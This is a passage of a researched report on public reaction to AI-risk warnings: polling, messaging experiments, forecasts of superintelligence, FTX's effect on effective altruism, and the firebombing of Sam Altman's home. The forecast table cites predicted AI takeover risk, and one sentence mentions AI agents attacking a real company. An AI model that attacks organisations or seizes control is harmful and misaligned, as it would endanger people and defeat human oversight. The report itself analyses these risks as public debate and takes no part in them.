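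Legislation did not keep pace with the warnings. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen complained in Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* that the only federal protections were still voluntary. By late September, the House was in recess until November.

#### The response in the polls

Coxon's resignation is the only one of the three cases with polls close to it on both sides. Reuters/Ipsos had been asking since March whether AI was having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times reports that 39% said so in the poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest figure in the series. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, the margin of error for the difference is

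1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61/1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64/1,277) = 0.038

The margin of error is 3.8 points, and weighting would widen it, so the 3-point rise could be chance. The true rise could also be 5 or 6 points, with the two samples too small to show it clearly. Even that would be modest after two weeks in which Coxon's post drew well over 100 million views. The question also asked about AI's effect on society today, whereas Coxon was warning about the future, so people could have fully believed him without changing their answer.

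Blue Rose Research found a jump in the importance voters attach to AI, which suggests that attention to AI rose much more than dislike of it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports a change, although the growth in concern since 2023 has come mostly from liberals. Republican voters don't seem to have followed Cruz and Luna, since 29% of them called the risks of AI very serious in that poll, compared with 45% of independents and 53% of Democrats.

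The most useful poll on policy came out a day after Coxon's thread. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. They supported it by 68% to 25%, and 63% of Republicans were in favor. Since the firm published the poll on 9 September, it must have done most or all of its interviews before Coxon resigned, so he can't have caused the strong support for a pause.

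Politico's poll a week later put support for a pause at only 48%. The two polls asked different questions, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Coxon drove voters away. Data for Progress described a specific bill that would set up a regulator, and only 7% of voters didn't take a side. Politico offered a choice without describing a bill, and 22% said they didn't know. In Blaze Media's breakdown, Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% against, while Harris voters favoured one by 58% to 28%.

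Alarm about extinction also had not ended Americans' wish to stay ahead in AI, though many would apparently choose safety if they couldn't have both. CBS News found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said developing AI safely was more important and 23% said staying ahead was.

None of these polls measured what people thought of AI safety researchers before and after Coxon spoke. About half of Americans believed that AI leaders meant their warnings, but Politico has published no earlier figure for comparison. The backlash from industry-linked accounts shows that his resignation made the field a bigger target, but not that the attacks persuaded anyone.

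### Jobs and children persuade better than extinction

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning's wording from the effect of everything else in the news, which polls taken after an event can't do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents to find out which warnings about AI would get the public to act. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

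They offer three explanations, all from general psychology. People who are reminded of death tend to become defensive and cling to what they already believe, and the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a blunt reminder. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI goes from useful to uncontrollable within months feels like fiction. Finally, people engage most with things that touch their own lives, such as losing a job or worrying about a child, and an AI takeover is outside anyone's experience.

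Search data are consistent with this. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

The paper's ranking of the messages is better supported than its explanations, because people might respond weakly to extinction for a simpler reason, such as thinking it unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the 1983 television film *The Day After* is an awkward case, because it changed opinion by showing a nuclear war that hadn't happened. They reply that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. Coxon's thread, posted ten months after their paper, is another awkward case. If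 reminders of death made most people look away, a post about everyone dying should not have become one of the most viewed of the year. But the paper is about joining a campaign, and people can view a post without doing that.

Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the answer because they work for organisations that want to mobilise the public. They also say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them personally. Their result is more credible because it goes against their own experience.

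However, a weak message isn't necessarily harmful, since the least effective of several warnings may still persuade some people. The published rankings don't include what respondents thought of the person delivering each warning, so they can't show whether talk of extinction lowers the field's reputation.

Warnings about extinction haven't replaced concern about AI's present harms, which is some reassurance to those in AI ethics who regard such warnings as a distraction. In the Anthropic survey, two and a half years after Yudkowsky's article, 64% of Americans worried about losing jobs to AI, 56% about losing the ability to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. Those figures might have been higher without the warnings.

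### The dispute over blunt speech

Soares thinks the field's mistake has been to sound embarrassed. In mid-2025, he argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners take their cue from the speaker, and will treat extinction as a shameful thing to believe in if the speaker does. He also sees no need for embarrassment when Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the field's most cited researchers all take the danger seriously.

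He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests dared to suggest only that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied by describing much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping everyone out, starting in perhaps three years.

Soares also argues that timid proposals make people suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to mention extinction explicitly and to demand strong, enforceable rules. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded that a slightly less controversial version might have become law, but Soares concluded that it had been too timid. Politicians such as J.D. Vance were describing AI rules as a way for big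 companies to keep out competitors. Soares thought this suspicion was natural, because someone who really believed that everyone was about to die would be unlikely to ask for an annual report.

Soares admits that the veto fits both theories, and he offers the endorsements for his book as better evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and the geneticist George Church also responded well. Soares reports that the endorsements surprised his friend enough to change their view of what Washington would tolerate, though the friend cautioned that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

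Endorsements are a favorably biased sample of opinion, because people who dislike a book usually decline to comment. Soares says that most people who work in AI declined, as did most elected officials, and that members of Congress who praised the book in private wouldn't do so in public. Still, five out of seven is impressive for people with professional reputations to protect. Biomedical researchers stopped citing innocent colleagues after a fraud, which shows how strong the urge to avoid association can be.

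One reader of the essay objected that arguments of the form "the chance is tiny but the stakes are huge" make people feel manipulated. Soares agreed, and calls that argument cowardly when it comes from someone who thinks the danger is substantial. Another reader found it annoying when people treat contested claims as obvious, because listeners then feel that the speaker either misunderstands them or thinks they are stupid. This reader advised stating concerns plainly while making clear which parts the listener may well doubt.

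Soares accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash, and says by courage he means the content of a message, not its tone. That leaves less disagreement than his essay suggests. His argument doesn't require speakers to claim that everyone will die, and they can be completely candid about a 10% risk, as Hubinger was. Blunt speech is most likely to damage the field's credibility when the speaker is also nearly certain, because listeners who think that certainty is unwarranted have a fair reason to trust the speaker less.

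The three cases support Soares on one point, since Coxon was blunt and members of both parties responded with concern rather than ridicule. But Yudkowsky was at least as blunt in 2023, and Congress passed no ban. Coxon had worked inside the companies, and he spoke two months after AI agents attacked a real company. Those differences probably influenced the response to him more than his choice of words did.

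Soares and Trippenbach could also both be right, since they are considering different audiences. Soares's evidence comes from officials and experts who have time to hear an argument, while Trippenbach and colleagues tested short messages on the public. A campaigner could reasonably talk about extinction to a senator and about jobs and children to the senator's voters, if the campaigner believes both warnings and wouldn't mind each audience hearing the other warning.

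### Forecasts that can fail

Warnings that give dates can be proven wrong in public. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", described the best-known forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. They expected AI to speed up AI research so much that it would pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028.

Kokotajlo had earned some trust with a 2021 forecast of AI's next five years. It turned out to be mostly right, though he predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen and expected American restrictions on chip exports almost two years later than they came.

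New forecasts for 2027 followed in November 2026, after METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, though anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version of the report, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

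Mowshowitz reported the reactions of Kokotajlo and of Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and gave his own view in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028 |
| Coxon | September 2026 | Things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027; AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
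| Hubinger | September 2026 | More than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion in 2027 is the baseline scenario |
| Christiano | November 2026 | A "material risk of AI takeover" within 6 to 12 months |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Somewhat less than a 50% chance that superintelligence able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 |

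Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputed such forecasts by comparing them with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. He found that AI could handle only much shorter tasks there than the forecasts implied, and that at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October. He used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hadn't published enough. METR's report was about Anthropic, so both his findings and METR's could be accurate.

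Suppose 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion. How much trust the forecasters should lose depends on how confident they were. Take a listener who can't decide between a forecaster who gave the event a probability *p* and a sceptic who gave it 5%, and who trusts them equally. If the event doesn't happen, the listener's trust in the forecaster should become

(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + 0.95)

If the event doesn't happen, the credibility of a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance falls from 50% to 49%. It falls to 39% for one who said 40%, and to 5% for one who said 95%. If the event does happen, the credibility of the forecaster who said 40% rises to 89%, so someone who gives a moderately confident warning can gain more credibility by being right than they would lose by being wrong.

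Hubinger's estimate would come through a quiet 2027 almost untouched. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk in any one year would be

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1%, so someone who agreed with him would expect humanity to survive the year with a probability of about 99%. Hubinger may well think the risk is higher in some years than in others, but surviving one of them would still be weak evidence against him.

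Mowshowitz makes a similar argument without the formula. He expects critics to say that a normal 2027 discredits everyone who thought it might not be normal, and writes that some are already preparing to. He compares this to blaming the forecaster Nate Silver, if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, for giving Donald Trump a real chance when others gave him almost none. Mowshowitz grants that the forecasters should lose some credibility. He shares many of their worries, so he has an interest in keeping that loss small, but his reasoning is sound for anyone who stated a probability and kept to it.

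But most of the public will never see the probabilities. Headlines left out half of what AI Impacts had asked about, and retellings of Yudkowsky's article left out the international agreement. Christiano's "material risk of takeover within 6 to 12 months" could easily become "AI will take over by next year". Someone who remembers it that way will judge him as if he had said 95%, and may judge researchers who never gave a date the same way.

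Forecasters can reduce this danger by saying in advance what they expect to see if they are wrong. Mowshowitz does something like this when he tells readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for life still being mostly normal in 2029. But far more people have heard Coxon's warning than any of the forecasts made in November, and his deadline for human extinction isn't until the end of the decade.

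## What did the collapse of FTX do to the reputation of effective altruism and AI safety?

No pollster measured what people thought of AI safety researchers both before and after those warnings. The effect of FTX's collapse is better documented, because Rethink Priorities was already surveying Americans about effective altruism (EA) when the cryptocurrency exchange failed.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, often called himself an effective altruist in public and said he was getting rich to give the money away. EA organisations promoted him. For example, 80,000 Hours had him on its podcast. At an EA conference in London in 2022, somebody handed out hundreds of stickers of him with the words "what would SBF do?" without the organisers' consent. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, after its customers tried to withdraw money that it had passed to Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

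AI safety was exposed to the collapse through its funding and its ties to EA. Many in EA had expected the FTX Foundation to become one of the movement's biggest funders, and the foundation's priorities included AI risk. FTX had also bought a stake in Anthropic. Many AI safety researchers had come to the field through EA, so they knew the same people and relied on the same few donors as others in the movement.

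### What the public noticed

The scandal didn't make EA noticeably better known. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reports a survey of 6,130 people from before the collapse, in which 19% claimed to have heard of EA and 2.6% still seemed to know of it after the strictest checks. A survey in October 2023, as Bankman-Fried's trial began, produced similar figures. So few people know the term that the surveys could have missed a small change, but they would have shown a large one.

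Attitudes toward EA also remained positive. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 compilation introduced by Ben West, then interim head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), includes a survey from February and March of that year. About 99% of the people who were aware of EA didn't mention FTX, and their view of EA was perhaps slightly more positive than before the collapse.

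People who knew about both EA and FTX rated EA about 1.5 standard deviations lower than those who didn't know about FTX. If ratings follow a bell curve, the typical person who knew about FTX rated EA lower than about 93% of those who didn't. The estimate is very uncertain because so few people knew about both, but Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2025. Among people who clearly knew what EA was, those who had heard of FTX rated EA 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who hadn't. Some of that gap may have other causes, because people who remember FTX probably follow technology and finance more closely than most and may have come across other reasons to dislike EA.

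Tracking opinion over time is harder. *Pulse 2024*, by Rethink Priorities, found that 51% of those who clearly knew EA viewed it positively and 38% negatively, which looks worse than the result from early 2025. But only around 50 of the 4,890 respondents can have known EA that well, so the margin of error on the 51% is about 14 points and the apparent recovery could be due to chance.

In the surveys, awareness of EA was no higher in 2025 than in 2024, and the share of Americans who had heard of FTX fell by three points to 16%. Some people in EA had expected the trial, and the books and films to follow, to make EA known to many more people as the fraudster's philosophy, but there is no sign of that in these results.

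Rethink Priorities also surveyed university students, whom EA tries hard to recruit, between November 2022 and February 2023. Of the 233 students who had encountered EA, 13 (5.6%, with a margin of error of about 3 points) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it.

The compilation originally said 18 students. After a reader pointed out that 18 out of 233 was 7.7%, which didn't seem so small, the author noticed that 18 students had mentioned FTX but only 13 of them had encountered EA, so the correct number is 13. The corrected text still describes these students as 1.1% of all respondents, but the earlier wording used that percentage for the 18. If 18 students were 1.1% of the sample, there were about 1,600 respondents, and 13 students would be 0.8%.

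The same reader thought the questions were a poor way to find out whether FTX had lowered anyone's opinion, and this seems right. A student could think less of EA because of the fraud and still answer that it was something to do with charity. The organizers of university EA groups didn't seem very worried, though. In May 2023, they rated their concern about how others on campus saw them at 3.8 out of 10, and the only two who mentioned FTX said they hadn't seen any effect.

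### What people inside EA thought

The reaction inside the movement was much stronger. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,312 people in EA about the crisis. Thirty-one percent had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly. About half had concerns about the leaders of EA's central organisations, but only a quarter about its principles. The people most involved in EA were more worried than others about the leaders and less worried about the philosophy.

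Respondents also rated their satisfaction with the community out of 10, at the time of the survey and as they remembered it before the collapse. The average fell by 0.54. Rethink Priorities described this as a small drop, but one reader objected that half a point is a lot, because people who are really unhappy with a community leave it and so scores on this sort of scale rarely go below about 7.

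The average also hides how unevenly people reacted. Of the 951 people who gave both scores, 53% reported no change, 4% were more satisfied and 43% were less satisfied. A third of those whose scores fell, or about 14% of the total, dropped by two points or more. Rethink Priorities combined the responses into a "probability of superiority", which adds the share who were more satisfied before the collapse to half the share who reported no change:

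0.427 + 0.5 × 0.532 = 0.693

If everyone had to choose, about 69% would be expected to say they were happier before. With no overall change, the figure would be 50%.

A year later, Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* put average satisfaction at 6.77, down from 6.99 in late 2022. The earlier survey was also taken after the collapse, so the 0.22 drop is a further decline, not a measure of the damage FTX did. The later survey had only 398 respondents, and the plausible range for the decline is 0.05 to 0.41.

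These comparisons rely on respondents' memories, which may be inaccurate. Respondents who could be matched across the two surveys gave an average score of 7.4 just after the collapse, but a year later the scores they remembered averaged 6.9. They may have misremembered, or been thinking of a low point some weeks after the collapse, when more details had come out. The estimate of a 0.54-point drop also relied on memory, but only over several weeks, and scores collected day by day during the 2022 survey also fell after the news broke.

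By the end of 2023, FTX was one of many complaints about the EA community. Of those who explained what they disliked about the community, 13% gave FTX as a very important reason, and 16% named an excessive focus on AI, existential risk and the distant future. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen further, and 41% of respondents thought EA had a leadership vacuum.

Surveys like these miss people who have already left, so they may make the community look healthier than it was. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) found that 84.1% of those who stayed thought they would probably still be involved in three years.

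### Donations and sign-ups

People's behaviour seems to have changed more than the public surveys suggest. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) gathered publicly available data from EA organisations and found that many of the measures had stopped growing or started to fall in November 2022. Staff at several of those organisations replied with corrections and other explanations for the changes.

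| Measure | After the collapse | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers to the EA newsletter | From gaining about 290 a month to losing about 150 | CEA corrected its data, which then showed a standstill from mid-2023 |
| New pledges at Giving What We Can, whose members promise part of their income to charity | Down about 70% | A book and a podcast had brought in unusually many people in 2022, and the charity had paused its campaigns |
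| Monthly donors to EA Funds | About 10% below the previous year in early 2023, and 20% below by September | High inflation and falling cryptocurrency prices |
| 80,000 Hours' website visits, newsletter sign-ups and applications for advice | Dipped in the first half of 2023, then recovered | The organisation had spent little on marketing in late 2022 |

Cryptocurrency prices can't easily explain the timing. Bitcoin had lost about two thirds of its value in the year before FTX collapsed, while the number of people giving through EA Funds kept growing. The number of donors usually grew by 36% between November and December, but in 2022 it grew by only 6%. A fall in Bitcoin also wouldn't explain why activity on EA's online forum stopped growing at about the same time.

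The effect of the scandal is harder to separate from the effect of the response to it. Luke Freeman, who ran Giving What We Can, said its parent organisation's board had told his team to pause its end-of-year campaigns around the time of the crisis. Some of the missing pledges were therefore due to the pause FTX prompted, rather than to people thinking worse of EA. Freeman agreed that people in EA underestimated the damage, but thought the analysis overstated it. He was less worried about the public knowing of the link to FTX than about existing members, including prominent ones, who had become reluctant to recommend the pledge.

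The Centre for Effective Altruism reports that engagement with its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate decreases over the previous two years.

### The people nobody surveyed

A scandal that few people hear about can ruin a movement's reputation with people who matter to it while barely changing the public's average opinion. Suppose that 2% of American adults know what EA is, and that all of them know about FTX and rate EA one point lower because of it. The average for all adults then falls by 0.02 points, which is too little for a poll to detect. If 80% of the journalists who cover technology know about both and react the same way, their average falls by 0.8 points. The 80% is invented, but the real share is surely far higher than 2%.

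Researchers would have to survey journalists, officials and donors separately to solve this, because even a bigger national poll would reach too few of them. If one adult in 5,000 belongs to some influential profession, a sample of 5,600 will contain about one of its members.

Nobody seems to have surveyed journalists or officials about this. In early 2023, Rethink Priorities did survey some unusually educated and well-informed Americans and found that most of them hadn't heard of EA either, but such people aren't necessarily journalists or officials. When a reader of the June compilation asked about machine-learning researchers, leading academics and the Bay Area technology scene, its author knew of no plans to survey them but said that data on how AI researchers see AI safety projects would be useful.

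The available evidence is anecdotal. The compilation includes claims that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. West found this plausible but guessed that EA's own policy staff overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles. Fundraisers reported that a couple of large donors had become more cautious about funding EA's growth, a few were giving more to fill the gap, and most had hardly changed. Some friendly organisations told people in EA that they no longer wanted to be publicly associated with the movement. Unlike a poll, these reports can't show how common such reactions were, and they would miss people who cut off contact without saying why.

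### Dropping the name

EA's leaders quickly condemned Bankman-Fried. Within days, William MacAskill, who had known him for years, said publicly that he was angry, and the staff who ran FTX's main grant programme resigned and condemned any deception by the company's leaders. After that, many EA leaders said little, citing legal reasons. One reader of the June compilation wrote that this silence had hurt their trust more than the crisis itself, because for months nobody explained what would change. MacAskill later said he wanted to distance himself from the idea that he was "the face of" EA.

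Ordinary members also distanced themselves, but mostly from the name. In the survey a year after the collapse, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA, 6% had stopped for good, and under 3% had stopped donating. "EA-adjacent" became a common self-description, including for some people who worked for organisations funded by EA donors.

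Anthropic's founders also avoided the label. In 2025, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she was no expert on effective altruism and didn't identify with the term. She is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. People in EA argued over whether Anthropic's staff were being honest about their connections to the movement. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, faced the same criticism, and some defended her by pointing out that her website displayed her membership of Giving What We Can.

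The argument produced several explanations for why people avoid the label, and FTX is only part of the story:

- Some are embarrassed by the fraud, or feel that leaders who should have spotted it let them down.
- Others agree with EA's ideas but not with its culture, and expect outsiders to confuse the two.
- Many at Anthropic disagree with other effective altruists about whether anyone should be building advanced AI.
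- People who want to seem impartial avoid joining any team, much as a sports pundit might not want to be known as a fan.

Many people in Britain who worked on EA's causes already avoided the label before 2020, years before FTX collapsed, partly because they saw EA as a question about how to do good and not as an identity. The survey did not record why the 31% stopped using the name, so we can't attribute all of those decisions to the scandal.

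Critics judge such denials more harshly. Gyges, who calls AI safety a cult, treats them as concealment. A PauseAI campaigner who still defends EA's principles called the retreat from EA irrational and cowardly, and complained that friends had helped EA's enemies destroy its reputation. Both would probably agree that evasive answers look bad. Someone who claims barely to know the movement invites journalists to search for old conference photographs. They would find little to expose if that person said instead, "I took their grants and like their charity work, but I disagree with them about AI."

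Dropping the label also hurts those who keep it. If the people with the most to lose are the first to stop calling themselves effective altruists, outsiders will judge the movement by whoever is left. Each person who drops the label then gives others more reason to drop it, even if nobody has changed their mind about the ideas.

### How much of this applies to AI safety

No survey measured opinion of AI safety both before and after FTX collapsed, so any effect on the field's reputation has to be inferred. The collapse is unlikely to have changed the general public's view much. Few people knew about EA, fewer knew about its connection to AI safety, and in 2023 most Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

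In the December 2022 survey, people in EA who gave more priority to AI and other long-term risks were less concerned about the crisis, trusted EA's organisations more, and were less likely to say they would avoid associating with EA in public. Those who gave priority to global poverty and mental health were more concerned. But AI safety also lost the money that FTX had been expected to provide, which harmed researchers whose grants disappeared, regardless of the field's reputation. A guess in the June compilation was that, apart from the loss of FTX's own money, fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered, while fundraising for EA as a movement had. If that guess was right, AI safety groups had a practical reason to present themselves as part of a cause rather than as part of EA.

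The collapse of FTX is a poor guide to what happens when a well-known figure says something extreme about AI. Bankman-Fried stole from customers, and his crime had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. People can reasonably ask why EA's leaders trusted him, particularly since some had allegedly been warned about his behaviour. But that question is about their judgement of people and money, whereas an extreme statement by a researcher raises doubts about the field's judgement of AI, which is the main thing it offers.

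Low public awareness protected EA in 2022, but it may protect AI safety less now, because many more people have at least heard of the field since the warnings of September 2026. Guides such as NPR's, which lists Bankman-Fried beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, can introduce readers to the fraud and the warnings on the same page.

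## What followed when violence was linked to fear of AI?

The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 was connected to AI safety much more directly than the collapse of FTX had been. The man charged with it had allegedly written about humanity's "impending extinction" and had posted in the online forums of two campaign groups.

### The attack and the court case

Before dawn on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. It burned the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. Prosecutors say the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston who worked part time at a pizzeria and attended community college. The FBI agent Villalobos alleges in *Criminal Complaint* (2026) that Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 a.m., hit the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that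 he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

The defendant faces state charges including arson, attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *TEXAS MAN CHARGED WITH TWO COUNTS OF ATTEMPTED MURDER* (2026), which also alleges that he travelled from Texas with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets. One of the attempted murder counts concerns a security guard at the house, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison.

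In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office announced two further charges, attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. The firearm charge seems to be about the firebomb, since federal law counts incendiary devices as firearms and Villalobos cites that definition, but some coverage took it to mean a gun. The U.S. Attorney promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism, although neither federal charge is a terrorism offence.

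Police found a document on Moreno-Gama, and he appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas that day. According to Villalobos, it opens with a "last warning" in which he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He also wrote that anyone who wants others to kill must "lead by example", and he listed the names and addresses of people who run or invest in AI companies. The document then discusses extinction, a subject AI safety researchers often debate. Unlike their work, it also includes a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take his survival as a sign from the divine to redeem himself.

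Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, and his public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", as Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and had recently developed mental health problems. Ward also said that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. She presumably meant this to help him, but it associated him with the peaceful campaign against AI just as the campaign groups were trying to show that he had little to do with them.

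Police have also looked for an accomplice. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned a San Francisco hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout for Moreno-Gama. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if others did help him, it would be harder to attribute the attack to his illness alone.

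On 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of standing trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyers weren't pursuing this for the time being. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. At that point, no court had decided whether Moreno-Gama did what prosecutors allege, or what state of mind he was in.

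### From 34 messages to "AI doomer"

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him and said that none contained an explicit call to violence, though someone had flagged one as "ambiguous". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he wrote in early December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and that a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. According to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher who maps the field's funding, he used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the holy war that humans wage against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

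Several months before the attack, he also joined Stop AI's public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he got a firm yes and never posted there again.

The suspect was more explicit with the producers of a podcast, *The Last Invention*. He told them that he had considered "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", according to Newsmax's *Altman Suspect Urged 'Luigi-ing' Tech CEOs* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. He was referring to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. But in a recorded interview for the same podcast, the suspect said of such violence, "it's not practical. It's not worth it."

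In hindsight these look like three missed warnings. At the time each was weak, and an example with invented numbers shows how weak. Suppose that one in 100,000 people who join such forums is planning violence, and that someone who is planning it is 50 times as likely as anyone else to post a message like the one in December. After reading the message, a moderator should put the odds that its author is planning violence at about

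50 / 100,000 = 1 to 2,000

Campaigners say "it's time to act" constantly, so a moderator who called the police each time would almost always be wrong. Three warnings together would be far more informative. If each were 50 times as likely to come from someone planning violence, and if they were independent of one another, the odds would become

50³ / 100,000 = 1.25 to 1

or about 56%. They wouldn't really be independent, since a person who talks loosely in one place probably does so in others, and the true figure would be much lower. But PauseAI, Stop AI and the podcast each seem to have known about only one of the three. Groups that warned one another about people who ask about violence might notice more, at the cost of passing on suspicions about many harmless members.

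News coverage soon made the connection to AI safety sound closer than it was. On 13 April, Fortune ran an Associated Press story, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), under a headline that called the accused man "a 20-year-old AI doomer". The story itself does not contain the word "doomer". A later version on a public broadcaster's website had a headline that mentioned the attempted murder charge but not doomers.

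Newsmax wrote in its headline that he had "urged" violence against executives, but reported in the article that he had considered it and then argued against it. (The document that police found does talk of advocating killing, but the headline was about the podcast.) Newsmax also described him as having "briefly participated in advocacy groups", whereas PauseAI would say that he had occasionally posted in a chat room open to anyone. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader of the Newsmax article could easily think he had attended meetings.

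In a blog post hours after the attack, Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker may have played a role, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). The profile is unlikely to have been a main cause, because it came out in the same week as the attack, and the hotel records in Maxwell's report show that Moreno-Gama was in San Francisco by that Monday. He had also been talking about violence against executives for months. The profile could have hardened his resolve, but he had probably planned the trip before he could have read it.

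### How the groups responded

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, responded on the day of the attack. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate about AI, and did not discuss the suspect. The institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman, so it had a stake in how people saw the campaign groups.

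PauseAI condemned the violence, denied that Moreno-Gama had ever been a member or had any role, and published the number of his messages. The number helped its case because readers could judge for themselves how involved he had been. But reporters also repeated it in story after story, which kept the group's name linked to the attack.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the news broke. She told Goldman that the server belonged to the global organisation and was separate from the channels her own group uses to organise. She also said that her group vets its volunteers and that Moreno-Gama had gone no further towards joining. This may well be true, but few readers will have known that PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations, and her explanation can sound like an excuse to somebody hearing of both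 for the first time.

Stop AI wrote on X that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism" and that it had removed both of its founders in 2025. One of those founders had allegedly assaulted a colleague and threatened to murder people at OpenAI, so "always" was hard to defend. A narrower claim, that the group had expelled a man who turned against nonviolence, would have been easier to believe and would have reflected better on the group.

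News coverage included the groups' denials, but not always where the readers who needed them would see them. In both versions of the Associated Press story, the groups' condemnations come about two thirds of the way down, after the surveillance footage and the threats. Goldman put them in her opening paragraph, but her article was about "the anti-AI groups facing questions after the attack", and that framing could still make the groups look like suspects. Newsmax put its only line about the groups' opposition to violence at the end.

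Weiss-Blatt granted that Elmore was "never advocating violence" and didn't accuse the groups of lying about their opposition to it. She objected that Elmore raises "the stakes about doom", and asked how long the people "fueling AI panic" expected to escape responsibility for where it leads. On this view, it doesn't matter how many messages Moreno-Gama posted or whether he was a member, since he could have absorbed the fear from a book or a video without joining a group.

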